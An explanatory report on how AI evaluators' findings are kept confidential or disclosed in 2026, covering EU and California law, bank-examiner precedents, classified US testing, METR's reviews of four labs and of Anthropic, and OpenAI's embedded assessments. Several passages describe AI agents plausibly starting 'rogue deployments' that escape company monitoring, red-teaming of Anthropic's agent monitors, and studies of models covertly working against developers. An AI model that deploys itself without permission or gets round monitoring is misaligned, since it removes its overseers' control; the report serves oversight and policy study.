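Staged disclosure gets harder when a model finds flaws in other companies' software. Before releasing Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic briefed senior US officials and industry figures on its capabilities, and at first it limited access to about 40 technology companies, RTÉ reported. The Treasury also called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation criticises the private briefing of the banks because it left no written record. The banks' lawyers had nothing to consult when deciding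 what to tell shareholders, and nobody could later establish what the officials had said. In June the government ordered a more regular channel, a voluntary clearinghouse to check reported flaws and distribute patches, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Some findings cannot be patched, such as a model's explanation of a dangerous biological technique. A tester can put such evidence in an annex that only named readers receive, and publish the report without it. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send full reports on the riskiest models to the European Commission, but may omit commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard from any summary they publish. Each additional reader of an annex could leak it, so whoever writes it has to decide which readers need the transcripts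 and which need only the conclusion.

### Inspection powers in Europe and redaction in California

American companies can refuse CAISI's tests, but a company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union can't refuse tests by the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission first asks for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts for the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission has to state the purpose of the demand, the reasons for it and a deadline. Since August 2026, it has been able to punish a refusal with a fine of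 up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply it, to keep what they learn confidential. The duty specifically covers trade secrets and source code, and also protects public and national security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must guard it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still warn other authorities about a danger. These duties apply without the company's agreement, unlike the terms AI companies have negotiated with private evaluators.

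The code of practice also requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing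 it.

This makes part of meta-transparency a legal duty. However, the company describes its own redactions, whereas the open letter on embedded evaluators calls for an independent inspector to do it. Under the five-year rule, investigators could at least compare the redacted and full versions later. SB 53 also requires companies to send the state's emergency office reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California exempts these from its public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request.

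Illinois has gone further. From 2028 its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors and publish summaries of the audits, according to MINT Lab.

### Bank examiners

Amodei modeled Anthropic's embedded evaluators on the government examiners who have worked inside the largest American banks for decades. Banks must let these examiners read loan files, internal reports and board papers. The examination report belongs to the regulator, and a bank that publishes its own report or rating without permission breaks federal rules. The freedom of information law exempts examination records from disclosure. An examiner who improperly reveals the names of a bank's borrowers can go to prison.

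Federal law also imposes a one-year cooling-off period, during which a senior examiner who has left the regulator can't take a paid position at a bank she recently supervised. The rule is meant to stop her from going easy on a future employer, and it doesn't prevent her from joining a competing bank. An AI company that fears losing secrets to a rival would need a rule that stops its former inspectors from joining competitors.

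Confidential examination can fail without the public noticing. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from examiners about its safety and soundness, about three times the usual number for similar banks. Depositors learned this only when the Federal Reserve published a review seven weeks later. Regulators defend the secrecy mainly because news of a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and cause a weak bank to fail. This reason does not apply to AI companies, which have no depositors.

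Regulators can also lose the secrets they collect. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), written for the securities industry, says that examiners used to read a bank's books on site but now increasingly receive the data electronically, which puts information from many firms in one place. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' e-mail, some of it about the condition of banks. An AI inspectorate that worked only on each company's own machines would be a less attractive target for hackers.

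Under Anthropic's plan, the embedded evaluators can publish their main findings, while bank examiners can't publish their reports. The evaluators also lack the examiners' power to order a company to change its behaviour. Banking is therefore a good precedent for letting outsiders work on site with wide access, but it offers little guidance on what they should tell the public.

### Classified results and the public

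A June 2026 executive order moved the US government's AI testing further into secrecy by telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the benchmark identifies "covered frontier models", whose developers can volunteer for a review before release. The companies may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect their intellectual property and restrict disclosure, according to Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates a lot of administrative machinery.

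A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but it had stopped publishing by November, according to ABC News. The White House completed the rules for the voluntary reviews in August but had not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

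There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Attackers could learn from published questions what the government worries about, and a terrorist could use a public ranking of models by how much they help with a biological weapon to choose one. But outsiders who can't see the benchmark can't notice if it tests the wrong abilities or if its threshold is too high. Developers also can't be sure in advance whether their models will count as "covered".

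Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to tell whether officials have softened a result. ABC News reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a result.

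Politicians from both parties have objected to CAISI's silence. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. CAISI had reported on censorship in a 2025 evaluation, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes. A report on censorship wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so the danger of the information can't explain the change.

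The argument for secrecy is strong for test questions and transcripts but much weaker for other details of the testing. A government could publish which version of a model it tested, when it did so, what access it had and what it broadly concluded, while revealing very little that would help an attacker. It could also run public tests alongside the secret ones, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Outsiders can repeat the public tests, and if they confirm the government's results, they have some reason to trust its secret tests too.

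Someone with a clearance but no stake in the result would have to check the classified part of the work. A congressional committee could do it, or an allied government's testers could, as UK AISI might for an American test. This check is most needed when the NSA is involved, because the agency might want to exploit a flaw that a test uncovered and because, according to Budd, the order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

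## METR's reviews of AI companies in 2026

An evaluator outside government can't classify its findings or order a company to hand over documents. Its agreement with the company determines what it sees and what it may publish. METR, a non-profit that works with most of the large American AI developers, tried different terms in two 2026 reviews, first with four companies at once and then inside Anthropic alone.

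METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, studies what AI systems can do without human help and how that could go wrong. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and took its present name when it became independent in late 2023. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It refuses cash from AI companies for such work but acknowledges that these five have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models.

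### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presented the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the month from 16 February. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit its reports to the company for approval, but the pilot did not.

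Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose and whether to attach its name to them, and METR used the approved facts in a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments but didn't need anyone's approval to publish.

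METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

A joint report can protect secrets roughly as averaged data does in a merger. METR could write that agents at one company had done something without naming the company. With four participants, this only partly hides the company's identity, because each of the others can rule itself out and guess among the remaining three. But an outside reader, or a criminal looking for the company with the weakest monitoring, learns less from a joint report than from four separate ones.

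A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth started and left. This option made it safer to join, but it also let a company wait for its private report and withdraw without public notice if it disliked the findings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, if the inspected country refuses to admit the accusing country's observer, the final report records the refusal.

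METR told the public about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. The companies also removed a number of details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mention these cuts.

METR says it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The need to maintain those relations led it to offer the silent exit and also affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Comparisons would have put pressure on the company furthest behind, but that company would also have been the most likely to withdraw.

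METR stands by its conclusions, and these omissions probably didn't change its answer about rogue deployments. But the report is of little help in deciding which company needs closer supervision.

Some of the evidence came from a more intrusive exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately, and METR included some of the findings in the pilot report. A detailed account of such vulnerabilities would be dangerous until Anthropic fixed them, because an outside attacker or a misbehaving model could use it.

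### Attacks on the evaluator

By the end of the pilot, METR, a small non-profit, had non-public information about four competing companies. It had published an outline of how it protects confidential material on 17 February, the day after the assessment period began.

METR had two notable security incidents in the first eight months of 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets a program use a company's models. The key worked only for models that were already public. In the other, someone systematically probed the parts of METR's computer systems that are reachable from the internet. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

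The incidents show that evaluators get attacked, but they are weak evidence that anyone was after the labs' secrets. A thief can use a stolen key to run models at someone else's expense, and almost every organisation with a website faces automated probing. The better reason to worry is that an evaluator with several clients holds confidential information about all of them, which is more than any single lab has. A spy who broke into its systems might find notes on Google and three of its rivals. The labs also spend far more on security than a non-profit can.

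### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could make dangerous advances faster than anyone can check them. The answer is also highly sensitive commercially, since it depends on how Anthropic trains its models and what is holding it back.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

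Anthropic's offer to METR included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

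Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. That was sensible for this question, since chatting with a model reveals little about how long it took to build. But METR had to rely on scores supplied by Anthropic, whereas in the pilot it could run its own tests on internal models.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a check it had agreed to, on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. METR could report publicly that the check was dropped, but a managed-access rule of the kind arms inspectors use would also have required Anthropic to propose another way to answer the question.

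The assessment came out on 5 November. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main published evidence is that a score combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

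Some of this relied on information that Anthropic could easily have withheld. A single jump in the spring of 2026, with otherwise steady progress, could explain the chart if it showed only public models. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. For a model that never went on sale, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. Competitors would like to have those dates and scores, so Anthropic gave up something of commercial value.

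### Most of the best evidence removed

Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR made heavy use of this meta-transparency. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

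A table in the assessment shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a lab gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe because even a description can give a secret away. In a passage Brinsa quotes, METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

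It is unclear how much stronger the redacted evidence is than the published evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the benchmark scores are only the part of its case it was free to publish, and that the full case is stronger. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might be less certain than Mowshowitz expects.

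Readers can compare what Anthropic told the public and METR about one finding, the effect of AI on the company's own research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a longer, private version. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

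The public sentence was true, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. Anthropic would make about 14 months of progress in a year at a factor of 1.2, and nearly 24 months at 1.97. Someone who read only the public version could not tell which factor was closer to the company's own view.

The vaguer wording protected no obvious secret. A competitor could not learn how to train a model from a factor of 1.97. Knowing the figure might encourage a competitor to invest more in automating its research, but in November Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about 2, so the figure can't have been very sensitive by then.

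Precision mattered here because some of Anthropic's safety rules depend on how fast its research is going. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the assessment. In the review, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

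Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. That is a strong reason to make the evidence public. If Cotra is right, then under its own rules Anthropic should already be treating its research as more dangerous. The published estimates range too widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, for outsiders to check her claim.

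### Anthropic's reason for the cuts

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, responded to critics on X. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the hidden details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their own work.

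This reason lets Anthropic defend the same redaction as both good business and a safety measure, two justifications that are usually separate. A list of the bottlenecks Anthropic faces, and of those it has overcome, is a trade secret. Anthropic's chief executive also argues that the whole industry is moving dangerously fast. If he is right, a leak that sped up five other labs would harm people who have no stake in Anthropic's profits.

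The safety argument may well be correct, but it is convenient for Anthropic and has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about how a leading lab works could help a competitor to some extent. It is also stronger for some of the redacted items than for others. An explanation of a bottleneck could save a rival months of work. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress reveals no methods, though it could still help a rival decide where to use its computing power. METR might have published such an estimate as a range, or said only whether it was above or below 2, but Anthropic was not obliged to offer a substitute for what it redacted.

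The argument also concerns publication. It gives no reason to refuse the evidence to someone who builds no models and can keep a secret.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

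Six METR employees received laptops, office space and internal tools from Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that quotes the company's announcement, reports these details and the terms for publication, which differ from those of the two reviews.

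| | Pilot, February–March | Assessment, August–October | Employee-like access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | Any non-public fact about itself | Any non-public information | Material in narrow categories set in advance |
| What METR may say about the cuts | METR notes those it considers highly relevant | Whether there were cuts and whether findings depended on them | How it would characterise them and whether it finds them justified |

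The new terms are better for the public in both respects. Anthropic can't veto a report, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The categories of information that can be redacted include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the architecture of Anthropic's models. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within them. In a lawsuit over source code, a judge would settle a dispute about what is protected.

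It is also unclear how much of the November report the new October terms would have allowed. Estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of future models do not describe model architecture, but Anthropic does count training information as commercially sensitive. METR's first report under these terms will be a better test of them than the announcement.

The evidence stays on company laptops that Anthropic controls, so a burglary at METR would not expose it. But months of access give six people more to remember than a single review would, and each new report could accidentally reveal a detail.

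Results can be hard to reproduce even when reviewers have wide access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference on the day of the announcement that reviewers need the right expertise for the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. Companies are unlikely to give a second evaluator the weights just to check the first one's work, so the public will mostly have to rely on one team's account of its findings.

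### Whether METR is independent enough

If the public can't see the evidence, a lot depends on whether it can trust the people who did. The writer SE Gyges thinks it can't, and says flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check. The piece was published four days after Amodei's essay named METR as a possible embedded evaluator.

Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts tokens from the labs, which can be worth millions of dollars, though it turns down their money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND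 Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

The remaining objections are that METR is much smaller than Anthropic and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

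METR's published work partly answers the concern that its staff would go easy on friends at Anthropic, because it includes criticisms they could easily have left out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to support it. Among other faults, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR disputed Anthropic's view of its own warning threshold and published the figure of 1.97.

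Still, METR has said that it left things out of the pilot report because it needed good relations, and readers can't know what else it left out. An evaluator can be honest in everything it writes and still avoid some criticisms to keep its access to companies. Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

The two organisations have close ties. The November assessment disclosed that a member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. By contrast, senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined.

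Such a move could leak secrets as well as weaken the review. A METR employee who worked on the pilot and then joined Anthropic might know non-public facts about its competitors Google, Meta and OpenAI. To prevent such leaks, a cooling-off period has to cover every AI company whose confidential information the evaluator has seen, including the one that is hiring. If it only kept evaluators from joining rivals of the last company they inspected, someone who last inspected Anthropic could still go to work there.

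Of Gyges's objections, METR can do least about its lack of authority. It can hire more people with its new funding and move to another building, but it can't give itself a legal right to stay at a company. Anthropic agrees in principle that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the proposal included a right of access that the company could not withdraw, it would address much of Gyges's case.

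### The request from Parliament

Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to read the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked to see the evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for a full, unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could accelerate other developers' work. Byrne replied the same day in a letter to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there might be a case for not publishing the material but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential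 disclosure" to a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair if Anthropic sincerely believes that faster rivals would make the world less safe. But its reasoning is a weak answer to his narrower request. The committee does not train models, so giving it the report would speed up other developers only if the report leaked.

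Anthropic has some reason to fear a leak. British parliamentary committees can publish evidence without the risk of a lawsuit, so their promises of confidentiality depend largely on their members' good faith. In 2018 another Commons committee compelled a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic may also expect that if it agrees to the British request, legislators in other countries will ask for the same material, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

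A reading room would deal with most of this. Committee members could read the full assessment at Anthropic's office in London, without phones, and leave their notes behind, much as experts read a competitor's source code in a patent case. They could then judge whether the missing evidence supports what METR wrote. They would still remember the conclusions, but few politicians could memorize a training method.

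## OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, eleven days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that would work inside the company. They were METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* came with a six-part protocol covering scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, talks with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication. Together with the terms the assessors have announced, the protocol amounts to a draft contract that another AI company could copy or improve.

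### Four assessors on different terms

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, seen from inside the model | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers |
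| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | The public, after redaction, and a board committee in full |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is two person-years of work, about four times what METR put into its review of Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and spanning Christmas and New Year. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

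Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. METR also refuses cash for such work. Goodfire's arrangement looks different because its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, citing a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run was sound.

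METR's terms were the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. In the first, METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The second concerns OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI had agreed to it only preliminarily.

### Limiting what each assessor sees

Under its scoping rule, OpenAI gives each assessor access "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Defence contractors use the same need-to-know rule. It limits leaks from memory, which are the hardest to stop. For example, a METR employee who later joins a rival can't describe alignment tests that only Transluce has read.

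An inspector rarely knows in advance what she will need. A gap in one log may point to a system outside her scope. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce's terms do not require the company to offer another way of answering the question, whereas a chemical plant would have to under managed access.

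The wording on sampling also needs to be more precise. METR's access includes sampling checkpoints and rollouts from the big training run, which keeps most of the run private. This is a good safeguard if METR draws the sample from a complete list. If OpenAI chose the sample, it could leave out a bad week without anyone noticing.

The secure environment mainly protects OpenAI from theft, because its material never has to be stored on an assessor's own laptop. It gives the assessors' secrets less protection, because Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models. A company that copied this arrangement should promise not to train on the assessor's questions. The evidence also stays in the secure environment, so if OpenAI later disputes a finding, Transluce will presumably need permission to look at the transcripts again.

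### What employees may say

Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the approved list.

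Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week in September to save computing power. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. If the logs were outside Apollo's scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation about monitoring and not received one, but not that the monitor had been off.

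Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information, and she may accidentally reveal a trade secret unrelated to safety. A formal statement also commits the company, which can't later blame a false one on a confused employee. Financial auditors likewise ask a client's managers to confirm their statements in writing. If the managers refuse, however, the auditor normally can't give a clean opinion, whereas if OpenAI refuses, the only consequence is a sentence in Apollo's report.

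The rule puts the engineer at greater risk, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a monitor was off, OpenAI learns that someone told Apollo. If only three approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI can probably guess who it was. A better contract would forbid the company to punish anyone for answering an assessor in good faith. It would also let the assessor send requests in batches that mix information from staff with information from documents.

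### The dismissals and the fear of talking

Employees had a recent reason to worry about this. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, apparently METR. The three replied about a week later in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in any way that went beyond their jobs.

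Their explanations differ. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations at the time, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang could read an executive's e-mail because she had helped with recruiting. She says she had asked for the access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor.

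Nobody outside OpenAI can judge these accounts without seeing the relevant policies and messages, but the letter's argument about the effect on colleagues does not depend on who was right. If behaviour that was normal in September can get someone fired in October, the three write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Koch (2026) argued more broadly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves.

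Under OpenAI's November protocol, employees on an approved list know that they may talk to Apollo, while other employees know that OpenAI will hear about any conversation they have. Those other employees are the most likely to stay silent, even though they may be the ones who noticed a problem.

It is not known how much the firings have silenced people. The main evidence is testimony from three people who have a grievance but know OpenAI well. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to give outside assessors less access. OpenAI then offered less access than Altman had promised, but it might have done so even without the firings.

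### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

The careers of the three researchers show why the protocol also covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a rival; Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester; and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo, one of OpenAI's future assessors. Researchers can just as easily leave OpenAI for such organisations and take its secrets with them.

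A cooling-off period slows these job moves, but it temporarily bars the inspector from the employers most likely to hire her. To be fair to her, the contract she signs before starting work should name those employers and state how long she must wait.

METR has the most complicated position because it has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic while it prepares to assess OpenAI. It could send different people to each company and keep them from discussing what they see, as merging companies do with a clean team. But with about 35 employees, it may struggle to find a senior reviewer for one report who has not read the other. Apollo Research has a different conflict because it will examine OpenAI's monitoring systems and offers its own monitoring product, Watcher. A ban on working for rival labs would not address this, but OpenAI could ask the six evaluators to stay off the Watcher team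 for a while.

Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds should stop OpenAI from rejecting people merely for having criticised it, provided that someone checks its reasons.

### Who settles a dispute

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which fits the White House accord's plan for a board committee that sees every report.

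Showing committee members the full report is one of the better parts of the arrangement. They already handle OpenAI's secrets, so it adds little risk of a leak, and they can compare the published version with the original to see whether managers cut the most alarming evidence.

But the committee is part of OpenAI, the organisation under inspection. Under its terms, Transluce can argue its case to the committee, but if it loses, it can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI. If the labs and the assessors agreed on a shared arbitrator, she could decide these disputes as a judge does in a lawsuit over source code. She would need a deadline of a few days, because six weeks is too short for a slow appeal.

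### What OpenAI may remove from a report

According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential information in Apollo's reports to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI can therefore still ask for unfavourable evidence to be redacted if it is also confidential.

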